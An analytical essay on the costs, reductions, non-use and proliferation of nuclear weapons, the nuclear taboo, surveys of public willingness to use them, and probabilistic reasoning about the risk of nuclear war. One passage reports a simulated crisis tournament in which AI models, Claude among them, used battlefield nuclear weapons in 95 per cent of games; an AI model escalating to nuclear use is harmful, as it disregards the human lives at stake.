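For fifty years nobody in the American government added up what its nuclear weapons had cost. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, did so in *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz. *Atomic Audit* found that the United States had spent at least $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars, about 29 per cent of all its military spending in those years. The expected cost of dismantling weapons and cleaning up waste brought the total to $5.8 trillion.

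Making the warheads accounted for only about 7 per cent of that total. More than half went on the bombers, missiles and submarines to deliver them, and much of the rest on command systems and defences. This helps to explain why there were so many warheads, since once the plants and aircraft existed, another thousand added fairly little to the bill. The total is an estimate by outside researchers, who had to divide up the costs of the many aircraft and ships with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The need for outsiders to calculate it suggests that accountability was weak.

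Control of costs and schedules has not improved much. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that America's new land-based missile, Sentinel, will cost about 81 per cent more than planned and is at least four years late. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed.

### How the arsenals shrank

The world has about 83 per cent fewer warheads than in 1986. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow. The first, in 1972, limited missile launchers and missile defences. A 1987 treaty went much further and abolished a class of missiles, those with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them, and each let the other's inspectors live outside the gates of one of its missile factories. The 1991 START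 treaty then cut long-range weapons.

But the main cause of the American cuts was probably the end of the Cold War rather than treaties. U.S. Department of Energy figures show that the stockpile nearly halved, from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 in September 1994, before START took effect that December. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. Another steep fall, from about 10,000 warheads in 2003 to 5,700 in 2007, followed a decision by President George W. Bush that no treaty required. Kristensen and colleagues point out that officials like to credit arms control agreements, but that most of the world's reduction happened in the 1990s.

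Treaties were better than the 1991 reductions at making cuts last and letting each side check on the other. Those reductions were quick partly because nobody had to negotiate inspections, but as a result the United States could not verify what Russia did with its short-range weapons. Russia still has nearly 1,800 of them. In February 2026 an American official said Russia's lead in these weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" and gave this as a reason for not keeping the old treaty limits.

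### After New START

Those limits came from New START, which took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and in 2023 Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges over American support for Ukraine (Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*).

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year and that the United States never formally replied. Trump wanted a new and better treaty, and his officials wanted China to be part of it. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage", saying that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister said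 Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date for it and did not mention negotiations to reduce weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the result useful but "woefully insufficient". It pointed out that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had made a stronger statement in 2022 and had been holding a formal dialogue since 2010 with few results.

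The number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total number of warheads in the world is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones faster than countries are adding new ones. Kristensen and Korda think that may soon change.

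### Two readings of the arms race

Critics of state control can argue that governments built far more weapons than they needed, despite warnings. Truman's scientists had warned him, Kennedy's administration knew that the missile gap was false, and Eisenhower signed a war plan that had horrified him. These leaders feared a real enemy and relied for advice on organisations that gained from building more, so they didn't have to be wicked or stupid to overbuild. Secrecy kept most people who might have objected from knowing how many weapons there were.

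Defenders of government custody can answer that the same governments got rid of more than 50,000 weapons, partly under inspection. They often add that only states could have done this, which is true mainly because only states had the weapons. A stronger argument is that concentrated custody made cuts easier. Two governments held almost all the weapons, so two leaders could agree to cut them, and Gorbachev could answer Bush in eight days. Dozens of competing owners would have found agreement much harder.

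The timing of the cuts weakens the defenders' case. The world's arsenal grew for four decades, and the largest reductions came only once the Soviet Union was collapsing. Arms control during the Cold War mostly slowed or regulated the race, with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as the main exception. Even those limits had some value, since the present build-up suggests that arsenals grow without them.

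### A race between states to build AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks the world is repeating the early nuclear race. He sees two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, and compares the American lead to the US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. He fears that China will not trust the United States to hold back as it did then, and will act first, perhaps by taking control of the waters around Taiwan and with them the supply of advanced chips. He wants the two governments to agree on AI arms control soon, and expects calmer relations between them to ease the competition between American companies.

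If Ferguson is right that the danger comes from the rivalry, nationalising the companies would not remove the danger. A state-run AI project would probably have a stronger motive to race than the companies do, because its purpose would be to stay ahead of China. Its officials might also know less about how far ahead they were. Anyone can now test the models that American and Chinese companies release, although the companies keep some of their best work to themselves. Two secret government projects would have to rely on spies and guesswork, as the Air Force did in 1958. Officials on each side would also get larger budgets the further along they believed the other side to be.

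Governments are already competing to put AI into their armed forces. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are adding it to the systems that control nuclear weapons, where it could give commanders less time to think and lead them to trust its answers too much. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's main role so far is in support work such as maintenance and training, not in launch decisions. Kimball wants promises that only governments could make: the nuclear states would formally commit to human control over any use of the weapons, report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits.

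Governments would also have to negotiate any limits on frontier AI itself, but they would not have to own the AI companies first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry that is largely private. Its member states pass laws that bind their chemical companies, and international inspectors visit the companies' plants.

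## Why has no nuclear weapon been used in war since 1945?

The United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. It bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, less than four weeks after its first nuclear test. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Presentation Speech 2024* (2024), for the Peace Prize to the survivors' movement Nihon Hidankyo, estimates that the bombs killed about 120,000 people and that a similar number died of burns and radiation in the following months and years. Other estimates of the total are lower.

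### One order for two bombs

American officials hardly debated whether to use the bomb, a choice that *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) calls "almost a non-decision". Officials had expected to use the bomb on Germany if it was ready in time, and when Germany surrendered first, most of them assumed they would use it on Japan. American bombers had already burned dozens of Japanese cities, so few generals or politicians thought that using an atomic bomb crossed a new moral line.

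The air force received an order on 25 July to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and more bombs as soon as they were ready. It did not need President Truman's further approval to bomb Nagasaki. On 10 August Truman stopped further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

These events suggest that rival arsenals may have prevented nuclear war since 1945. The United States used the bomb almost as soon as it had one, when no other country did, and no government has used one since its rivals got them too. If deterrence fully explains this, the absence of nuclear war is not evidence of good stewardship.

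The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the first Soviet test in August 1949. After using the bomb in a total war against Japan, it did not use it again during the monopoly, although some officers and commentators urged it to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb too. But it had few bombs and little reason to use them, because it fought no major war in those four years. The Korean War began ten months after the Soviet test.

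### Deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. A leader considering a first strike has to compare the gain with the damage from retaliation, multiplied by the chance that it would happen. If retaliation would destroy twenty cities, even a one-in-ten chance of it is an expected loss of two cities, and hardly any war aim is worth that. Deterrence works only if enough of the victim's weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive the first strike.

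In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling thought deterrence was why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other. He added that neither ever faced a military emergency that might have tempted it to take the risk. Tannenwald also finds deterrence a convincing explanation for the superpowers' restraint from the late 1950s, when Soviet forces became able to hit the United States.

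If deterrence explains why no nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945, most of the credit belongs to the rivalry between nuclear states and little to their stewardship, because fear of retaliation restrains a brutal or careless government about as well as a careful one. Governments do deserve some credit for keeping the decision to launch in few hands and for building forces that could survive an attack, since a leader with such forces has less reason to fire first in a crisis.

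But deterrence does not explain many cases of non-use. Tannenwald points out that the United States lost in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan, and that neither enemy could have retaliated with its own. Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries that had them. China fought American troops in Korea, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991. Their leaders presumably did not expect a nuclear response.

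### A taboo, a tradition or a convention

Tannenwald's own explanation is a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong. It can restrain leaders who hold the belief, and also those who think it is nonsense but fear how others would react. She argues that the overall pattern makes no sense without the taboo, though she doesn't claim that it explains every case. Her evidence is mostly what American leaders said in private. They complained about a taboo and called nuclear use immoral, which they would have had no reason to do if they had weighed only military advantages and disadvantages.

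T. V. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that non-use is a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo. He thinks states hold back because using the weapons would have catastrophic effects and ruin the user's reputation. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* calls this restraint "self-deterrence". A government that follows a tradition still considers nuclear weapons an option, which a taboo would rule out, and might use them if the stakes outweighed the damage to its reputation.

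Schelling attributed the non-use of nuclear weapons to a convention. He argued that they are different largely because everyone treats them as different. By about 1960 the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, but this did not make them acceptable. A rule against any use is clear to everyone, whereas a limit on size would be easy to stretch. Schelling also thought the convention grew stronger with age. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the bomb, as if those years were an investment that a President would throw away by using it.

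These explanations differ in how much credit they give to the governments that held the weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces the taboo largely to protest movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons. The American government resisted the taboo for years because it wanted to be free to use its weapons. If Tannenwald is right, much of the credit belongs to people who never had custody of a bomb. Paul and Schelling give more credit to the custodians, who had to value their reputations or see the point of keeping the record of non-use unbroken.

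### Korea

When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, American forces were in danger of defeat. The Soviet Union had the bomb but could do little to the United States with it. Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were under "active consideration", and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to argue against using them.

Truman's military chiefs had practical objections to using atomic bombs in Korea. They wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and worried that the bomb would no longer frighten anyone if it was used and failed to decide the battle. But Tannenwald notes that officers who wanted to use the bomb found plenty of targets, while those who did not found hardly any. State Department officials warned that Asians would see a second atomic attack on them as racist. Truman later said that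 he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Even so, in April 1951 he approved sending nuclear cores to Guam, and the American commander in Korea received authority to answer a major air attack from outside Korea with atomic weapons.

President Eisenhower was much more willing to use atomic weapons. His National Security Council discussed doing so seven times in the spring of 1953. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted to "break down this false distinction" between atomic and other weapons, and Eisenhower agreed that somehow the taboo had to go. In May the council approved a plan to attack China the following year if peace talks failed. One general explained that mustard gas would drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts so that atomic weapons could kill them. A few weeks later China accepted terms.

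Schelling thought that Eisenhower's public remarks about using atomic weapons like bullets were more exhortation than policy. That may be true of the speeches, but Eisenhower made the 1953 remarks privately to his own advisers, so he was not bluffing an enemy. Tannenwald concedes that Chinese decisions strongly influenced the outcome, but argues that the taboo at least discouraged a casual decision and allowed time for a truce. Truman deserves credit for not using nuclear weapons in Korea, but Eisenhower's government deserves much less because it had approved a nuclear attack and then did not need one.

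### Vietnam and the Gulf

The best evidence for the taboo comes from Vietnam. By 1965 the United States had thousands of small nuclear weapons, which could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways. Johnson's officials worried about drawing China into the war, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, recalled that fear of nuclear retaliation had very little to do with their restraint. Robert McNamara said he had privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, which contradicted the official policy for defending Europe.

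In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, tried to interest State Department planners in nuclear weapons for Vietnam. He described devices that would use a nuclear explosion to hurl metal or conventional explosives at the enemy, so the target would suffer no nuclear effects. In one version the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners still objected. Their objection is hard to explain by military disadvantages or civilian deaths, but it fits both a taboo and Schelling's idea of a bright line.

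President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few associates planned a huge attack on North Vietnam, possibly with nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after large protests that October. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo restrained him even though he did not share it. But the protesters were objecting to the war and did not know about the secret plan, so their effect on Nixon is weaker evidence of a taboo specifically against nuclear weapons.

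In the 1991 war against Iraq, American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Schelling believed that if Iraq had killed many American troops with chemical weapons, and the President had decided to escalate beyond conventional weapons, the armed forces would have chosen nuclear ones. According to memoirs that Tannenwald cites, President George H. W. Bush had already ruled out using nuclear weapons in December 1990. He could do so because his conventional forces were far stronger than Iraq's.

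Schelling was especially struck by Soviet restraint in Afghanistan, where he never heard anyone suggest that Moscow might use nuclear weapons. But scattered guerrillas were poor targets, and Soviet leaders have left a less complete public record than American leaders. His evidence from Europe is stronger: in the 1960s the Soviet government insisted that any war there would be nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft to carry conventional bombs. This effort to preserve the chance of keeping such a war non-nuclear counts in its favour as a steward.

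### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned other countries that if they interfered they would face consequences unlike any in their history. In September, with his army retreating, he said he was not bluffing. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, because it had sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s. American officials were seriously worried that autumn that Russia might use a nuclear weapon, when Ukrainian troops were close to trapping a large Russian force near Kherson. Russia withdrew the force instead. It responded with conventional weapons after Ukraine occupied part of its Kursk region in 2024 and used drones to destroy some of its long-range bombers in 2025.

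Each explanation fits part of what happened in Ukraine. The United States had warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences", which is deterrence on behalf of a country without nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping publicly opposed nuclear use in November 2022, and Russia depended on Chinese trade, which it could have lost by damaging its reputation. Nuclear weapons might also have achieved little against dispersed Ukrainian troops. Without records of what Putin and his generals discussed, nobody can say which explanation mattered most.

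Russia's government gets little credit for restraint, since it used nuclear threats to protect its invasion of Ukraine. The threats probably helped keep NATO troops out of Ukraine and slow deliveries of some Western weapons. Schelling had observed that states had successfully used nuclear weapons for influence, though not on battlefields, for sixty years.

### Would voters object?

Fear of public anger may keep a leader from using nuclear weapons, so researchers have tested how angry the public would be. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans had only a weak dislike of using nuclear weapons and judged them mostly by their military usefulness.

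Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then recreated the choice of 1945 with Iran in place of Japan. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, describes the options. The President could send troops on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 of them, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Different groups of respondents read about different kinds of bombing:

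- **A nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians:** 56 per cent preferred it to the invasion.
- **A conventional strike killing 100,000 civilians:** 67 per cent preferred it.
- **A nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians:** fewer than half preferred it.

The first two figures come from the researchers' own summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*. Another group was also offered a peace deal that would have left Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. About 41 per cent chose the deal, and 40 per cent still chose the nuclear strike.

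Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) quotes Sagan's finding that 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranians to save 20,000 American soldiers. That figure includes people who preferred the invasion but would back a President who chose the bomb. Support was also lower for the nuclear strike (56 per cent) than for the conventional one (67 per cent), although both killed the same number of civilians. This suggests that some people object to nuclear weapons as such, though the objection falls short of a taboo.

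Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key survey question with changes and got more hopeful answers. Carpenter told UMass Amherst that the right wording can get people to say almost anything, and the pair used the most neutral question they could. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that nearly half of one group rejected both options and suggested others, such as withdrawing or hitting only military targets. Their criticism of the two-option question is fair because presidents usually have more than two choices, although an adviser who wants to use the bomb might well present only two.

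Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) found that Israelis were the most willing, the British were the least, and the French were about as willing as Americans. *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz, 2024) reports experiments in the United States and India in which between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear attacks on targets that could not retaliate in kind. People were no more critical when an ally carried out the attack than when their own country did. Dulles and others, who feared that America would lose its allies if it used the bomb, may therefore have overestimated the public reaction abroad, although a mistaken fear can still restrain a government. A longer article by Schwartz (2024) cites a survey in which Russians disapproved more of a nuclear attack on NATO than of a conventional one, but this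 may reflect fear of NATO retaliation.

The best evidence that people care about the type of weapon comes from Allison, Herzog and Sukin's *Too brutal for war* (2026). They showed 1,046 Americans pairs of possible military strikes, randomly varying the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most, but with deaths and the chance of success held constant, nuclear weapons were still less popular than any other weapon, including chemical and biological ones.

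These surveys show a real public aversion to using nuclear weapons, but one that gives way fairly easily when soldiers' lives are at stake. Public opinion is therefore a poor safeguard, and some leaders deserve more credit for their restraint. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. Five years later, Truman refused to repeat them, even though a good many voters would probably have supported him.

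AI models seem to show even less of this aversion. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated crises between models, including Claude and Google's Gemini, in which 95 per cent of the games involved some use of battlefield nuclear weapons. The models were surely trained on text about the taboo, which suggests that it may depend partly on horror at what happened in Hiroshima and not just on knowing the rule. The result may also reflect the fact that nobody could die in the game.

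### Why only nine countries have the bomb

Defenders of state control also credit governments with keeping the bomb from spreading. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the lower number may partly reflect successful diplomacy.

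The main agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they work towards disarmament, and requires all other members to do without them and accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United States also offered its allies protection, which reduced their need for their own bombs, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Nuclear-armed governments deserve considerable credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even if they were also protecting their own advantage. But much of the restraint came from governments that never had custody of a nuclear weapon, including Sweden and Switzerland, which gave up the idea of a bomb without an American guarantee.

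Governments also did a great deal to spread the technology. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear program until 1960, and France helped Israel build the reactor that made its plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States. China is widely reported to have given Pakistan a bomb design. Each supplier had diplomatic or commercial reasons that it considered sufficient at the time.

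Diplomacy could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to make. Producing it takes years and large plants, so other governments can often detect the work and interfere, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. If one skilled engineer could make a bomb in a garage, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the alliances would have had far less effect.

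### The Khan network

This system failed worst with A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan in 1975 so that it could watch him. Khan later ran Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory, and from the late 1980s he and his partners sold equipment abroad. They tried to supply Libya with a whole enrichment plant, using parts from a factory in Malaysia and a trading company in Dubai.

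In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German ship diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme that December and handed over bomb drawings. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network had supplied Libya, confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without permission. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. How much Pakistan's army knew is still disputed.

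Either answer reflects badly on Pakistan as a custodian. If the army approved the sales, the state itself spread the technology. If it did not, the head of a secret national laboratory ran an export business for more than a decade without anyone stopping him. Secrecy and Khan's status as a national hero would have made him hard to question. But Libya's experience also shows how much the difficulty of producing bomb material limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Libya had money, designs and crates of equipment, but never managed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

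### Theft and terrorism

No one is known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon, and no terrorist group has exploded one. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former Russian security chief, said dozens of portable bombs were missing. Russian officials denied it, and none has turned up.

Terrorists have tried to get nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, looked for uranium in Australia and for a warhead in Russia. It found neither, so it made sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult could make a chemical weapon in its own buildings, but it had no way to make weapons-grade uranium. Schelling also thought that terrorists who got a bomb might threaten to use it instead of exploding it, though this is hopeful speculation.

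Nuclear terrorism has therefore not happened mainly because the material is hard to make. That difficulty protects people only if governments guard the material they have already made, and they have not always done so. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts. He kept each theft within the losses the plant treated as normal, so nobody noticed. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with neighbours who had stolen some batteries. He had taken far less than the 25 kilograms or so that international inspectors assume a first bomb requires.

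Starting in the 1990s, the United States spent billions of dollars helping Russia and its neighbours secure nuclear material, which may be the best example of good stewardship in this part of the record. But it did not always guard its own material well. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Oak Ridge, reached the building where the United States stores much of its weapons-grade uranium, and had time to paint slogans on the wall.

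## How much does a record without nuclear war prove?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and defenders of state control treat this as their best evidence that governments can handle a dangerous technology. The strength of that evidence depends on how lucky careless governments would have had to be to get through the same 81 years without a nuclear war.

### What 81 years can rule out

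Suppose nuclear war had the same chance of starting each year from 1946 to 2026, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of avoiding war for all 81 years is then the chance of avoiding it for one year, raised to the power of 81. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, that is 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in 81 years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
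| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |

A world with a yearly risk of 3 per cent would probably have had a war by now, so the record is fairly strong evidence against a risk that high. It is very weak evidence for choosing between 0.1 and 1 per cent, because 81 years of peace are only about twice as likely at the lower figure. The difference between those two risks matters a great deal for the future, as the last column shows. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares the way risk accumulates to flying, where someone with a 1-in-100 chance of a serious delay on each flight will probably have at least one such delay over 100 flights. Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up over the long term.

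People's conclusions should also depend on their initial beliefs. Bayes' theorem multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. After 81 years without nuclear war, someone who in 1946 thought yearly risks of 0.1, 1 and 3 per cent equally likely should put about 64 per cent on the lowest and 6 per cent on the highest. A pessimist who started with 10 per cent on the lowest and 45 per cent on each of the others should now think 1 per cent the most likely, with a probability of 60 per cent. Both should be more optimistic than they were, but they still disagree about which yearly risk is most likely.

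Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning such a record into a forecast. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With no nuclear wars in 81 years, that gives 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent for the next year. The rule assumes that the risk is constant and that the years are independent. It also assumes that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible at the start, which implies a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in 1946. Statisticians often use a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100 per cent and lowers the estimate to 0.6 per cent.

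Another approach uses no starting beliefs and calculates how high the yearly risk could have been before 81 years without nuclear war became surprising. The chance of such a record falls to 5 per cent when the yearly risk is just over 3.6 per cent. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 3.7 per cent. This "95 per cent upper bound" still assumes constant risk and independent years, and it isn't an estimate of the actual risk. It is also not very reassuring, since a yearly risk of 3.7 per cent would mean a nuclear war about every 27 years on average.

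All these figures are based on a period that begins just after the only nuclear attacks in history. If 1945 is included as a year with a nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives an annual probability of 2.4 per cent.

Constant risk is the least realistic of the assumptions. President Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, according to Bunn. If he was right about 1962, and every other year carried a risk of only 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through the whole period without nuclear war was still about 62 per cent. So the record is compatible with one very dangerous year among 80 safe ones. In that case the average risk is a poor guide to next year's, which depends mostly on whether there is another crisis like Cuba.

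The risk may also have fallen over time, as the online essay *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argues. One reader mostly agreed but gave the historical record less weight, because some close calls may remain unknown, especially in states less open than the United States.

### What near misses add

There has been no nuclear war to study since 1945, but there have been dozens of false alarms and accidents that might have led to one. Their harmless endings are compatible with a wide range of odds that any one of them would lead to war. If ten incidents had each carried a 5 per cent risk of war, the chance of all ten ending harmlessly would have been about 60 per cent. If each had carried a 25 per cent risk, that chance would have been about 6 per cent.

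The podcast host Julia Galef ran into this problem in a 2021 conversation with Toby Ord, which *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes. Galef would have put the risk of war at about 25 per cent for many of the famous near misses, but together those figures made the absence of war so surprising that Galef began to doubt them. Ord agreed that such totals suggest the individual estimates are wrong, and said people had written very little about how to assign probabilities to past events when the outcome is known.

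In a student paper, *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Reed (2022) treats surviving each of four incidents as a coin flip, which makes the chance of surviving them all about 6 per cent. The incidents are the Damascus missile explosion, Goldsboro, the submarine B-59 and the Norwegian rocket. Reed chose 50 per cent because nobody can know the real odds, but that surely overstates the risk of war. A nuclear explosion in Arkansas would have been a disaster without necessarily starting a war, and Russian officers could see that the Norwegian rocket was heading away from them.

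People can draw opposite conclusions from the same incidents. *How good is humanity at coordination?*, a post about how effective altruists read nuclear history, describes two camps. One sees a "total mess" of near misses and reckless decisions, and concludes that people can't handle extremely dangerous technology. The other sees that no weapon has exploded by accident or in war since 1945, which it considers the best possible outcome. The post takes the pessimistic view and suggests that this difference partly explains why the optimists give lower estimates of the risk from AI.

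Both readings are possible because a near miss involves two facts: something went wrong, and something stopped it from getting worse. The yearly risk of war by this route is the number of incidents per year multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. Suppose nothing else is known about the incidents, and apply Laplace's rule to them:

- **13 harmless incidents in 81 years**, the number in the Chatham House study, give a chance of 1 in 15 that the next one leads to war. The yearly risk is then about 1.1 per cent.
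- **100 harmless incidents in 81 years** give a chance of 1 in 102 for the next one. The yearly risk is then about 1.2 per cent.

Discovering another near miss hardly changes the estimated risk of nuclear war. It makes incidents look more frequent but each one less likely to lead to war, and the two effects almost cancel. A long list of near misses is therefore not, by its length alone, evidence of either danger or safety.

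Near misses are useful when we can independently judge how likely the last safeguard was to fail. Goldsboro is a good example because Sandia knew of other cases in which such switches had moved by accident. Someone who also knew how many such switches had been through similar accidents without moving could roughly estimate the failure rate. We have no comparable cases to count for B-59, because we can't repeat the argument aboard with a different third officer.

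An accident may also change the risk by frightening people into acting. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nuclear experts on how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would affect their forecasts of a much larger catastrophe. About half said they would raise their forecasts, but roughly 15 per cent said they would lower them, because they thought the accident could be a wake-up call. A small example is the new testing centre NORAD set up after the false alarms of 1980.

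### How much was luck?

Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, said that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war over Cuba because they "absolutely lucked out". Donald Rumsfeld, who held the same office, said that the Cold War "wasn't won through fate or luck" and credited resolve and courage. Hatfield quotes both men in *Luck in war* and partly agrees with McNamara, finding that luck helped shape how the Cuban crisis ended.

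The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has made the most sustained case for taking luck seriously. The argument of Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, runs roughly like this:

1. There are limits to how well anyone can predict or control a nuclear crisis, so some crises may have ended peacefully for reasons that nobody in charge controlled.
2. Officials and scholars who treat the peaceful ending as proof of control learn the wrong lesson.
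3. Their overconfidence is itself a danger, because it makes the next crisis look more manageable than it is.

Pelopidas also rejects the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. The article draws on previously unused French sources about the Cuban missile crisis and finds that the overconfidence present in other nuclear states is particularly acute in France. If this is right, each further year without nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk is low, but it could also make governments a little more complacent.

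One objection is that luck is easy to claim afterwards and hard to test. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war was 44 per cent, and it is not obvious that such an outcome counts as lucky. Galef's doubt leads to another objection. If twenty crises had each carried a 25 per cent risk, the chance of escaping all of them would have been about 0.3 per cent, so it becomes more plausible that the risks were smaller or that an unnoticed safeguard was working. Chance and choice are also hard to separate. The political psychologist Rose McDermott notes that leaders can't always control what others do in a crisis but can still choose how to respond, and that some have more self-control than others. The faulty chip, for example, was bad luck, but comparing its output with the radars was a sensible procedure.

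These objections are good reasons not to infer a high risk from the word "luck". They weaken Pelopidas's warning about overconfidence much less, because it holds as long as some of the escapes were outside anyone's control, as the B-59 incident shows.

### Could survivors see the danger?

Another reason to distrust the record is that people can look back only on a history that someone survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this leads survivors to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have killed them.

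Their example is a huge volcanic eruption with a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and a 10 per cent chance of leaving survivors. Of 100 planets in this position, 50 would have an eruption, and people would survive on five of those. With the 50 planets that had no eruption, that makes 55 inhabited planets, of which five, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took this frequency at face value would put the risk at 9 per cent when it was 50 per cent, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. If an eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common eruptions were.

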